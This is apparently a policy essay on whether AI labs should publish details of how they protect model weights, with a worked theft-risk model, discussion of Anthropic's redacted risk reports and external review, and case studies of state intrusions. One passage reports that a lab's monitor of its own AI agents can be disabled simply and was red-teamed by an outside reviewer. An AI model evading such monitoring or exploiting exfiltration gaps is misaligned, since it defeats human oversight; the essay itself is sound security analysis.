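Publication adds 2 × 0.1 × 0.10, or 0.02, thefts a year in the top tier and 40 × 0.9 × 0.004, or 0.144, in the mid tier. The row for thefts before publication counts both informed and uninformed attackers. In the top tier, nine in ten attempts have the higher success rate of 0.30 and the rest have a rate of 0.20, which gives 0.58 thefts from two attempts.

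Top-tier services commit 86 percent of the thefts that occur before publication but only 12 percent of those that publication adds. Publishing the details therefore does damage, as defenders of secrecy say, even if critics are right that strong states mostly know them already. Even if every top-tier service already had the details, publication would add 0.144 thefts a year.

Publication may also do some good, because legislators, investors or customers who read the page may press Larkfield to improve its security. To make up for the damage, that pressure has to cut thefts by about 19.5 percent, from 0.840 back to 0.676.

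Now suppose that Larkfield publishes only its posture. A thief who reads that Larkfield expects to stop criminal groups, but not the intelligence service of a major state, learns very little about how to get in. If the statement raises an uninformed attacker's chance of success by 0.002 in the top tier and 0.0001 in the mid tier, it adds 0.0004 and 0.0036 thefts a year, respectively. The total is 0.004 instead of 0.164. Outside pressure has to cut thefts by only about 0.6 percent to offset that.

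Most of the difference comes from the assumption that information about security posture hardly helps an attacker. Someone who thinks it helps more can assume larger gains for the attacker, but those gains would have to be about forty times larger for the two kinds of publication to do equal damage.

### What the result depends on

Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter most when Larkfield publishes implementation detail.

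| Change | Added thefts a year | Cut needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.164 | 19.5% |
| Every top-tier attacker already has the details | 0.144 | 17.1% |
| Only half of top-tier attackers have them | 0.244 | 29.0% |
| Half of mid-tier attackers have them | 0.100 | 11.9% |
| Mid-tier attackers make 20 attempts, not 40 | 0.092 | 12.8% |
| The details raise mid-tier success to 0.003, not 0.006 | 0.056 | 7.8% |
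| The details raise mid-tier success to 0.012 | 0.380 | 35.2% |
| The details don't help mid-tier attackers at all | 0.020 | 2.9% |

The result depends most on how much the details help a mid-tier attacker. Only evidence from real attacks can show whether the assumed tripling of the chance of success is roughly right. The result changes little if all top-tier services already have the details rather than nine in ten, although people argue far more about that share.

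The cut needed to break even doesn't depend on the overall level of danger. An expected 0.676 thefts a year may be far too high for a real lab, but if every success rate in the calculation were ten times lower, the added thefts and the total would shrink in the same proportion, and the cut needed would still be 19.5 percent.

But the number of attempts may change. If the time saved by a published page let top-tier services make 2.2 attempts a year instead of 2, that would add another 0.06 thefts, three times the 0.02 that the table shows for them. This effect, which the basic formula leaves out, is the strongest reason to care about how much time an attack takes a capable service. A posture statement could also change the number of attempts. If an admission of weakness drew four more mid-tier attempts a year, they would add about 0.01 thefts, more than twice the 0.004 from the statement itself.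 A credible claim of strength might deter criminals instead.

The break-even figures also assume that outside pressure reduces every kind of theft by the same proportion, which may not be true. The reviews reported in December 2026 put Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below SL3. With money and effort, a lab at that level can do a lot to stop criminal groups, but stopping a top-tier intelligence service is far harder. If pressure on Larkfield prevents only mid-tier thefts, it has to cut them by 68 percent to offset publishing implementation detail, but by only 4 percent to offset publishing posture.

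### If some thefts do more harm than others

The calculation so far counts every theft equally, but a major state might do far more with stolen weights than a criminal gang could. If a top-tier theft does ten times the harm of a mid-tier one, the harm that publication adds, measured in mid-tier thefts, rises from 0.164 to 0.344. Total harm rises much faster, from 0.84 to 6.24, because most thefts are top-tier to begin with. The cut needed to break even therefore falls to 5.5 percent.

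This makes the case for publishing depend on stopping the attackers who are hardest to stop. If outside pressure works only against mid-tier criminal attackers, preventing all their thefts would offset only 0.24 of the 0.344 that publication added. Publishing posture could still be offset, since that would require mid-tier thefts to fall by less than 8 percent.

The weighting also makes the disputed question of what strong states already know matter again. If top-tier thefts count ten times as much, the necessary cut is 5.5 percent when nine in ten of these services already have the details, but 18.3 percent when only half do. For someone who worries mainly about China, the case for labs publishing how their defences work therefore depends heavily on whether China already knows.

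A weight of ten may be too high. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a thief who can't use a stolen research idea may sell it to someone who can, and a gang could do the same with stolen model weights. The gang could also post them online, where every intelligence service could download them. If a typical mid-tier theft did twice the harm of a top-tier one, the cut needed to offset publishing implementation detail would rise to 28.5 percent.

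## Publishing the level of protection and withholding the details

In the worked example, if Larkfield, the fictional developer, published how its defences work, outside pressure would have to prevent about a fifth of all thefts to make up for the damage. If it instead published which attackers it expects to stop, outside pressure would have to prevent under one percent. These numbers are made up, but the gap between them suggests a compromise. A lab could publish which attackers it expects to stop, and perhaps a list of its controls, while withholding implementation details and open weaknesses. An outsider would read everything and report publicly on whether the published part gives a fair picture.

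The outsider matters because Larkfield can write in a posture statement that it expects to stop criminal gangs, whether or not this is true, and nobody outside can tell.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) proposes making a version of this compromise law. Large developers would describe their security programme publicly "at a general level" and give a government agency detailed documentation on request. They would also hire people to try to break in, and tell the agency which categories of weakness were found and how far repairs had progressed. Knowingly false statements in required disclosures would be illegal.

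This proposal would still hide a lot from the public. A developer that discovered a theft of its weights would have 15 days to report it to the agency, but the report would be exempt from public records laws. Voters might learn of the theft only if the company or the agency chose to announce it.

### The ten controls

Anthropic's own risk reports are the best available test of the compromise, because the company already publishes a posture and a control list. In May 2025 Anthropic named a few kinds of control, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must authorise access. By February 2026 the list in Anthropic's risk report had grown to ten:

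- Four make stolen credentials less useful. Staff log in with hardware keys and only from approved devices, privileged cloud users have to log in again every hour, and sensitive systems reject requests from unapproved network locations.
- Three restrict what someone can do from inside. A second employee must approve access to weights, only pre-approved software runs on staff computers, and barriers separate more sensitive parts of the network from less sensitive ones.
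- Three concern getting the weights out. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave, blocks copying to cloud storage outside its perimeter, and collects logs centrally to look for suspicious patterns.

A competent thief would guess most of this. The hourly login is an exception, and it counts as an implementation detail because an attacker can learn from it how long a stolen session is likely to last. But it shows a strength, and an attacker can't extend the time limit just by knowing about it.

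Anthropic's stated level of protection is more informative than its list of security measures. The company aims to stop most non-state attackers, such as criminal groups and corporate spies. This aim excludes state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and "sophisticated insiders".

A footnote defines that last phrase by access rather than cunning. It covers any insider who has persistent access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. An ordinary engineer could qualify, so the people Anthropic doesn't claim to stop include many of those who work closest to the weights.

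Since RAND expects SL3 to stop insiders, a reader who knew RAND's scale and read the footnotes could have worked out from the February posture that Anthropic probably fell short of that level in at least one respect. The ratings that the press reported ten months later fit that conclusion.

### What the redactions hide

In February, Anthropic cut a passage from a footnote on the two-person approval rule. It also removed a whole appendix, including the title, and gave "public safety considerations" as the reason both times. Readers can see that the approval rule has an unstated qualification, but not whether it matters.

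Suppose Larkfield states on its website that two people must approve any access to the weights, but leaves out an exception. If the exception covers only test servers that hold no weights, the omission harms nobody. But if it lets the engineer on call at night approve her own request, a bribed engineer could access the weights alone during her next night shift.

Anthropic published its next report on 14 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). As in February, it put nation-state attackers with novel zero-day chains out of scope. According to the security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company added that no frontier developer is currently secure against such attackers. It also expected the problem to get harder, because new computing capacity comes from providers with uneven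 security and because each obstacle to copying a model by legitimate-looking means, such as stricter customer checks, makes stealing the weights more attractive.

The list still has ten controls, but the blogger reports that Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without saying which six. In February, readers could tell where the redacted text belonged.

Suppose a customer wants to know whether one dishonest employee could steal the weights. She is relying on three of the ten controls: the second approval, the limit on outgoing data, and the block on outside storage. There are 210 possible combinations of six controls with hidden caveats, and only seven include none of her three. If every combination is equally likely, she has a one in thirty chance that none of her three controls has a hidden caveat.

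Some of the caveats may be trivial, so her reasoning could still be right, but she can't rely on it. If Anthropic named the six controls, she could tell whether it holds, but the list would also show a thief where to start looking.

The most serious objection to publishing the level of protection and withholding the details is that the information a worried reader most needs may also be what most helps an attacker. Sorting information into grades doesn't remove this conflict, because a caveat on a published control is often an implementation detail or an open weakness, and the published control can mislead without it.

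A lab can state the overall effect of the caveats without publishing them, for example that none of them would let a criminal group take the weights. An external reviewer who has read the caveats can then confirm or dispute that statement. A thief would learn little from it beyond the lab's general level of security. Anthropic's proposed law includes a similar standard, under which someone who reads only the public version of a risk report should be able to reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk to someone who has all the company's information. However, the standard applies to four categories of risk (biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control and automated research), which do not include the theft of weights.

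### Weaknesses the lab knows about, and one it didn't

Anthropic sometimes discloses that a weakness exists but withholds how to exploit it. In August, it disclosed that its system for monitoring its own AI agents misses some of their activity and can be disabled in simple ways. The unredacted version describes these methods. According to the blogger's commentary, Anthropic left them out of the public version to keep them out of search indexes and AI training data. It may be concerned that a future Claude model could learn from the public internet how to avoid being monitored.

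Anthropic also disclosed a serious failure after fixing it. From May 2025 to April 2026, workers at the vendors that supply human feedback used its models without the filters meant to block help with biological weapons. This affected roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The setting that disabled the filters also prevented any record of what they would have caught. A later review of stored conversations found no evidence of worrying misuse.

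At the time of Anthropic's February report, the filters were off for those workers, and only the vendors had vetted them. The report still listed real-time filters among Anthropic's protections, along with manual vetting of users who had exemptions. Anthropic had not noticed the gap, so an external reviewer who read every redacted word in February would probably have missed it too.

Reading the full document can expose a lab that is hiding a known problem, but testing is needed to find problems the lab has missed. In February and March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. In an equivalent test of security for model weights, outsiders would try to steal the weights or a harmless file of the same size.

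### When Anthropic must call in a reviewer

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, requires external review when a report both covers "highly capable" models and has a "significantly redacted" public version.

A report counts as significantly redacted if it omits information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important for judging the overall level of risk, and if those omissions keep someone with only the public version from meaningfully assessing whether they agree with Anthropic's conclusions. For now, a model counts as highly capable if Anthropic determines that it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

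By July 2026 Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had reached version 3.4, which kept both conditions but changed some of what surrounds them.

| | Version 3.0, February 2026 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory review | Highly capable models and significant redactions | The same, and also whenever Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one |
| Marking of redactions | No explicit duty to mark each one | Anthropic discloses that each one exists and aims to justify it briefly |
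| Choice of reviewer | Anthropic consults its board and the Trust | The Trust must approve |
| Staff who see the unredacted report | All with regular clearance | At least 200; others with regular clearance see a minimally redacted version |
| Division of the work | Not mentioned | Different reviewers may take different sections |

The blogger thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust, an oversight body Anthropic set up, had not requested a review of the August report, and recommends that the Trust request one next time.

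The rule's condition about capability is odd when applied to weight security. How much a model can speed up AI research has little to do with whether a reader can judge how well its weights are protected. A model below the threshold might still help someone make a biological weapon, which is a reason to guard its weights. Under the rule, Anthropic could redact its entire account of that model's security and would not need a review unless the Trust asked for one.

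This loophole may be closing. In an amended securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expected from future models. That appears to satisfy the first condition, so whether the loophole still applies to the next report may depend on whether the report's redactions are significant.

Anthropic also decides whether a report counts as significantly redacted. Its chief executive, its board, the Trust or the officer in charge of the policy can each declare that it does. If none of them does, the policy relies on employees who have read the full version to object. A report that hid six of ten caveats could plausibly qualify if an outside researcher thought that theft contributed much to the overall risk, but someone who thought theft a minor contributor could disagree in good faith.

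The rule requires reviewers to comment on the redactions as well as the risk, which gives outsiders the opinion of someone who can see the redacted text. Reviewers describe the general nature and scope of the redactions, say whether they agree with Anthropic's stated reasons for them, and judge whether the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's. They also say whether anything redacted bears on their disagreements with the report.

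The rule requires reviewers to have experience testing AI models for dangerous abilities and tendencies, and Anthropic considers it particularly important that they know how such tests can mislead. The criteria don't include expertise in computer security, which would best equip a reviewer to judge weight security. Version 3.4 lets Anthropic divide a report by subject, so it could give the security appendix to a specialist, but it isn't required to.

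### A verdict without most of the evidence

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's documents, usually with few complaints about redactions. In a pilot review, METR (2025) found the redactions justified on balance. For a later report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, METR (2026) read five passages that the public could not. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which revised its review of the February report, also drew on a draft of an internal review and on answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no further redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted.

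In the review it published in November, METR instead studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at the company for over eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

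METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the top that Anthropic let METR publish its highest-level conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers, which is a commercial or competitive reason rather than a concern about theft.

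METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, which is far better than not knowing, but they can't check the estimate.

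Checking would have been useful because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. A reviewer's verdict can substitute for evidence fairly well when any competent person would interpret that evidence the same way. But RAND's own experts disagreed about what would work at the highest levels of model-weight security. Two honest reviewers could therefore read the same unredacted appendix and publish opposite verdicts, and the public would have no way to choose between them.

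Even so, METR used its access to find something that outsiders would have missed. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research by a large amount, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, where the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

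The public wording was true but left out a caveat, which mattered because the policy had set its threshold at a doubling. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had in July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A withheld caveat about a lock could matter in the same way if it determined whether the lab could stop a criminal gang.

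METR's reviews cover what AI models might do and how fast they are improving, not how hard they would be to steal. The Opus 4.6 sabotage report included an appendix on weight security, but Anthropic wrote that report to argue that the model posed no significant risk of dangerous autonomous action. Outsiders have evidently assessed weight security too, since somebody produced the ratings that the Financial Times reported, but there was no plan to make those ratings public.

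### Can a reviewer bite the hand that feeds it?

Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment but did accept free use of the company's models, mostly for analysing data. METR's willingness to disagree in public is some evidence of its independence.

A reviewer can depend on a company for access as well as money. Anthropic decides whether METR gets the access it needs, and Anthropic also had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's November assessment. A reviewer that expects to ask for access again next year has a reason to press only its most important objections, even if nobody threatens it.

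The Responsible Scaling Policy excludes reviewers with a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff. It also warns against teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies, so a team that gets nine-tenths of its income from them would technically pass. However, reviewers in a formal review may publish any concerns they have, as long as they don't disclose confidential information.

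Anthropic's proposed law would go further in reducing a developer's influence over its reviewers. An industry-wide fund or the government could pay the reviewers, and an agency could rate them on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning. In high-stakes cases, the agency could assign highly rated reviewers to developers at random, so that a lab couldn't seek out a lenient one. Developers could start a shared fund without a law, but random assignment requires someone with the authority to assign reviewers whom developers can't refuse.

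### What the laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, their cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased model weights. The law does not explicitly require them to name the attackers they expect to stop. A developer could list respectable practices without stating the level of protection they provide.

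The law lets a developer redact what it must to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for the redaction allows. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years, so an investigator could later check whether the justification was honest, but no independent reader has to check the justification when the document is published.

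SB 53 also counts the theft of weights as a reportable incident only if it results in death or injury. Developers may therefore not have to report a theft that has not yet hurt anyone. Anthropic's proposed law would drop that condition.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 also make large developers publish safety frameworks. The Illinois law adds annual independent audits from 2028, so it comes closest of the American laws to providing the outside reader that the compromise requires. How much the audits help weight security will depend on what the auditors examine and how much of their findings becomes public.

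Developers who sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to setting a security goal that specifies which attackers their protections should stop, including outsiders without state backing and insiders. They give the EU's AI Office their full safety framework but publish at most a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. They may remove anything from the summary that would undermine their security or expose sensitive commercial information.

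European officials learn a developer's level of protection, but voters may not. The redaction clause would let the developer withhold it only if publication undermined security or revealed commercial secrets, and it's hard to see how "we don't expect to stop a major state" does either. A reluctant developer could more easily use the clause about necessity to justify withholding it.

### How nuclear regulators handle the same problem

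Verification is one of the four things a working regime needs, according to RAND's study of compliance in other industries. American nuclear regulation shows that verification is compatible with secrecy.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes a general description of the attackers a nuclear power plant must be able to repel. They are well trained and willing to kill and die, and they may have help from an insider. The Commission keeps the specifics, such as the attackers' exact numbers and weapons, from the public. At least once every three years it stages a mock assault on each plant to see whether the guards can stop it, and it reports the results to Congress, partly in unclassified form.

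Its rules also exempt plants from building special protection against attacks by an enemy of the United States, including a foreign government, because defending against those is the country's job. Anthropic draws the line in a similar place, but with weaker justification, because copying model weights carries little risk for the attacker, while attacking a nuclear plant on behalf of a foreign state could start a war.

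The biggest difference is that the Commission sets the threat every plant has to defend against, while an AI lab chooses which attackers to put in scope and then reports that its security addresses them. An external reviewer can confirm that Anthropic is well protected against the attackers on its list without asking whether the list should include others.

Other industries rely less on staged attacks. American chemical plants that held dangerous substances used to submit security plans to the government, which kept the plans confidential and sent inspectors to check them, until Congress let the programme lapse in July 2023. Health regulators rely more on investigating failures after they happen. Hospitals and insurers have to report large breaches of patient data, which the government investigates and lists publicly.

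Learning from breaches suits health care because breaches there are common and most are survivable. The nuclear approach fits the security of model weights better, because a regulator who waited for a theft would learn about the weakness too late.

### Each full copy is another thing to steal

A document that lists a lab's defences and their exceptions is itself valuable to thieves, and external review gives it more readers and possibly creates more copies. Redacting a reviewer's version would reduce this risk, but Anthropic's policy does not let the company redact a passage merely because it is sensitive or might leak.

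A few reviewers add little to the danger if they are as careful as the staff. Suppose that Larkfield has 2,000 employees, and that each person with the full document has a one in a thousand chance per year of leaking it or losing it to a hacker. The chance that it gets out within a year is 86 percent if all the employees can read it, and 18 percent if only 200 can. Five reviewers would add less than half a percentage point to either figure.

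| Who can read the full document | Chance that it leaks within a year |
|---|---|
| All 2,000 employees | 86.5% |
| 200 employees | 18.1% |
| 200 employees and five equally careful reviewers | 18.5% |
| 200 employees and five reviewers who are ten times as risky | 22.1% |

These figures are illustrative, and they treat every leak as independent, though leaks from a break-in at Larkfield's document server would not be. But they suggest that a lab worried about copies should look first at its own staff. Anthropic's change from letting all regular-clearance employees read the unredacted report to guaranteeing access for at least 200 could matter far more than whether METR also reads it.

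That change also has a drawback, because the policy relies on employees to object when the public version hides too much, and with fewer readers there are fewer people who could object.

A small non-profit that reviews AI labs is unlikely to guard its computers as well as a leading AI company does, and if it reviews several labs, it may hold material from all of them. A state that finds Anthropic or Google hard to penetrate might try the reviewer instead. Anthropic's proposed law would require anyone whose privileged access could be misused to have security that matches the sensitivity of that access. It would also forbid evaluators from copying or keeping confidential information.

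Reviewers can avoid holding copies by working at the lab, as METR's staff did for the November assessment. But they then depend on the lab for access to their evidence, which makes it harder to revisit a judgement after they leave. For most of a risk report, that drawback may outweigh the benefit. Reading in a locked room seems reasonable for a page listing the exceptions to ten security controls, and the reviewer can still leave with a one-sentence verdict on whether the exceptions change which attackers the lab can stop.

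## What state services have learned about their targets' defences

Hiding the exceptions to a lab's ten controls does nothing to stop a top-tier attacker that already knows them. Critics of secrecy say such attackers usually do, and their best evidence comes from Rob Joyce, who took charge of Tailored Access Operations, the NSA's hacking unit, in April 2013. In *Disrupting Nation State Hackers* (2016), a rare public talk about what most frustrates people who break into networks, he said that his unit knew networks better than their designers "in many cases", according to The Register's *NSA’s top hacking boss explains how to protect your network*.

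His teams worked in six stages: reconnaissance, getting in, securing a lasting foothold, installing tools, moving through the network, and collecting the data. During reconnaissance they examined the target electronically and sometimes physically. They identified the key people and important email accounts, then kept watching until they found a way in. It might be an employee working from home, an unauthorised device, or a heating controller on the same network.

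Much of what state services learned would never appear on a lab's website, because the lab wouldn't know it. Larkfield can publish only what it believes about its own network, and Joyce's teams looked for places where such beliefs were wrong. One example was an administrator's password left inside a script. NSA staff who had tested a network and reported its weaknesses sometimes came back two years later and found the same weaknesses still open. An honest page about Larkfield's controls would add little to this knowledge, which supports the critics' argument.

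But Joyce also said that "well-run networks really do make our job hard" (Ferran, 2016, *Head of NSA's Elite Hacking Unit*). Nothing frustrated his teams more than being inside a network and knowing where to find what they wanted, but having no way to reach it. A thief who has read a lab's email but can't reach the servers that hold the weights is in the same position.

His testimony has limits. Few services can match the NSA, he didn't say how many cases he meant by "many", and a spy chief has some interest in seeming to know everything. He also chose what to reveal, and *NSA Top Hacker* (Hackett, 2016) notes that he never mentioned one of his unit's formidable techniques, which inserts malicious code into ordinary internet traffic. Accounts of particular intrusions are better evidence, because investigators had to establish what the attackers took.

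### The manuals at the Office of Personnel Management

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) keeps the US government's staff records, and in 2014 it also held files from background checks on people who had applied for security clearances. Attackers had been in its network since July 2012, according to Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016). OPM learned of them on 20 March 2014, when the government's computer emergency team warned that data was leaving the network (Krebs on Security, 2016). Security consultants have tied the hacker groups involved to China.

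These attackers took information about the defences. At a June 2015 hearing, recorded in the House Oversight Committee's *OPM Data Breach* (2015), OPM's chief information officer, Donna Seymour, said they had taken "some outdated security documents about our systems" and some manuals about the servers and their environment. She agreed that someone could learn about the system's infrastructure from them. The committee's staff later wrote that the material amounted to a roadmap to the network and to the users most worth targeting.

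Officials played this down. Seymour said that the attackers had not obtained specific configuration diagrams and that many of the manuals were commercially available, Federal News Network reported. The head of the emergency team agreed that the documents contained nothing specific to OPM's architecture. On their account, the attackers got little more than a list of controls. The committee's staff, who eventually read the documents, wrote that the stolen data did include architecture information, which would have given the attackers some implementation detail.

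It's also unclear how much the documents helped. While OPM watched the first intruder, a second logged in on 7 May 2014 with credentials from a contractor, KeyPoint. OPM expelled the first intruder on 27 May and thought it had solved the problem. The second stayed, and in July and August copied the background-check files on 21.5 million people. Jason Chaffetz, chairman of the House Oversight Committee, predicted at the hearing that the stolen manuals would turn out to have let the attackers come back. The committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016) treats the manuals as critical to understanding the first breach, and the committee concluded that the breaches were likely connected and possibly coordinated.

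However, 99 percent of OPM's users needed only a password to log in, and an intruder with a working password has much less need of a manual. The committee's staff thought that requiring a second form of identification would have cut off the intruder's access, regardless of what the intruder had read.

OPM will never know exactly what the attackers learned, because it kept too few logs. A committee staffer estimated that it had no usable records for about 17 months. This is a problem for both sides of the argument over secrecy, because a lab may have no way to find out whether a foreign service already has its implementation details, and would have to guess when deciding what to publish.

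The public learned about the manuals much later than the attackers did. In July 2014 OPM's director, Katherine Archuleta, told a television station that there had been no breach in security and that no information had been lost. She later explained that she had meant personal information. Seymour testified about the manuals 15 months after OPM discovered the intrusion.

Even then, Congress had trouble getting the documents. The committee asked for them in August 2015 and received heavily redacted versions in September. In January 2016 OPM let members read the full text without keeping copies, and it handed over unredacted copies on 16 February, 13 days after the committee issued a subpoena. By then the thieves had held the same documents for nearly two years. I can't think of a closer match to the critics' complaint. However, OPM was a government agency covering up an embarrassment, and the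 documents were already out of date when the thieves took them.

### What Microsoft knew about the Russians

On 19 January 2024 Microsoft (2024) announced that Midnight Blizzard, its name for a hacking group backed by the Russian state, had broken into its corporate email. The attack began in late November with a password spray, in which attackers try a few likely passwords on many accounts. One password opened an old test account, whose permissions let the group into a very small percentage of staff mailboxes, including those of senior leaders and cybersecurity and legal staff. Microsoft noticed on 12 January, about seven weeks after the attack began, and told the public a week later.

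Microsoft's investigators thought that the Russian hackers known as Midnight Blizzard had first looked for information about themselves. Spies who learn what defenders know about them can keep the methods that haven't been noticed and drop the rest. Swire thought that secrecy works unusually well for surveillance such as hidden cameras. The hackers tried to get around the secrecy of Microsoft's monitoring by reading its defenders' email.

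If the group had already known what Microsoft knew, it would have had no reason to look. So as of November 2023, Microsoft was keeping something secret from one of the most capable services in the world. But that secrecy depended on the security of an old test account whose password was weak enough to guess.

In March Microsoft reported that the group had used information from the stolen emails to reach some of the company's source code and internal systems, and was trying to gain further access. It was also trying to use secrets that customers had shared with Microsoft by email. Some parts of the attack, including password sprays, had grown as much as tenfold between January and February. Microsoft suspected that the group was using what it had learned "to accumulate a picture of areas to attack", as the mosaic theory describes.

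In January Microsoft said there was no evidence that the hackers had reached source code or AI systems. By March there was evidence that they had reached source code. An attacker may have learned more than a victim's early account shows.

Neither announcement revealed what the emails said about Midnight Blizzard. The public therefore knows what the Russians were looking for but, unlike the Russians, does not know whether they found it.

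### Learning about one company by robbing another

F5 sells networking equipment that 85 percent of the Fortune 500 use, according to a letter from the chairman of the Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee. On 15 October 2025 the company told investors that a state's hackers had had long-term access to the systems where it develops its BIG-IP product. According to F5's *Form 8-K* (2025), they took part of the source code and information about undisclosed flaws that F5 was still working on. Some of the stolen files showed how a small percentage of customers had set up their equipment.

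The flaws were open weaknesses and the customers' settings were implementation details, so the hackers obtained what a lab would withhold under the compromise between secrecy and openness. F5 said it knew of no critical flaws among those it had not yet disclosed, and of no attacks using any of them. But FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01* (2025) quotes a warning from the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, that the source code could give the hackers "a technical advantage" and help them find zero-days.

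F5 discovered the intrusion on 9 August, and in September the Justice Department approved a delay in announcing it. The public learned of it 67 days after the discovery. According to the Senate letter, the hackers had access as early as 2023. F5 didn't name a country, but the law firm Lowenstein Sandler told clients that the intrusion had been attributed to a China-based espionage group.

Of the three intrusions, this is the most worrying for a lab that relies on secrecy, because the attackers learned about the defences of companies they had not necessarily attacked. Suppose Larkfield's firewall came from a supplier that had been breached as F5 was. A foreign service could study the firewall's code, pick out an unfixed flaw and perhaps read Larkfield's settings, all without touching Larkfield's network. Keeping the supplier's name off Larkfield's website would not hide it from the service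 if the stolen customer files revealed it. The service still wouldn't learn about anything Larkfield had built itself and never shared with a supplier.

| | OPM | Microsoft | F5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What attackers learned about the defences | Old security documents and system manuals | Undisclosed; they wanted to know what Microsoft knew about them | Source code, unfixed flaws and some customers' settings |
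| Earliest reported access | July 2012 | Late November 2023 | Possibly 2023 |
| When the victim found out | 20 March 2014 | 12 January 2024 | 9 August 2025 |
| When the victim confirmed it publicly | 24 June 2015 | 19 January 2024 | 15 October 2025 |
| Delay between the two | 15 months | 7 days | 67 days |

In each case a state service, or a group linked to one, learned things the victim was hiding long before the public heard of it. These cases support the premise that top-tier attackers *can* learn a target's defences. They give less support to the claim that such attackers know them anyway, because these attackers had to break in to find out.

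All three were also caught. Defenders of secrecy count detection as a setback for attackers, but it doesn't seem to have been a large one here. At OPM, another intruder was already inside when the agency expelled the first, and Midnight Blizzard responded to discovery by attacking harder.

### What an employee can carry out

An employee can learn about a lab's defences without breaking in, because they work behind them every day. The best-known AI case concerns Linwei Ding, whom Google hired as a software engineer in 2019. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. He had taken thousands of pages of confidential material about Google's AI technology, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing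 AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that the documents were about AI chip technology, which he wanted for a startup in China.

Ding's espionage convictions no longer stand, though people still cite him as proof that Beijing has agents inside AI companies. On 20 August the judge threw out part of the verdict, Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. He acquitted Ding of the espionage charges but upheld the theft convictions, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The theft had been "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", and the evidence didn't prove that Ding had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government. Ding is appealing against the remaining convictions, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned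 over US AI trade-secret theft* reports.

Ding stole technology rather than a description of Google's security, but he may have understood some of that security. Prosecutors alleged in 2024 that he had copied material into a note-taking app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, which helped him escape immediate detection. He may have known what Google's monitoring would miss, or he may have been lucky. Either way, he had found a gap, and a foreign service that recruited someone like him could have asked about it.

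An attacker may be able to obtain a lab's research ideas without copying any files. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 routes by which an attacker might obtain such ideas, six of which had no counterpart in RAND's earlier study of model weights. These six include drawing an idea out of someone in conversation, exploiting former employees, and reading a screen over somebody's shoulder. Such routes matter more for ideas than for weights because an idea can be very short. Experts at the study's workshop said that even a breakthrough as important as the attention mechanism behind today's language models could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

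Descriptions of defences are often smaller still. "The alarm goes off at 20 gigabytes" is seven words long, while the weights that the alarm protects take up two terabytes. Limits on outgoing data can't stop an engineer from saying those words in conversation.

Applying the RAND study to defences is a stretch, however, because it concerns the theft of technology. The study points out that a good training technique can improve one model after another, whereas the alarm threshold is useful only against Larkfield. Far fewer people would therefore bother to collect the threshold. The study also recommends dividing information up so that few employees know all of it, which is easier for an alarm threshold that perhaps five people need than for a training method that a whole research team uses.

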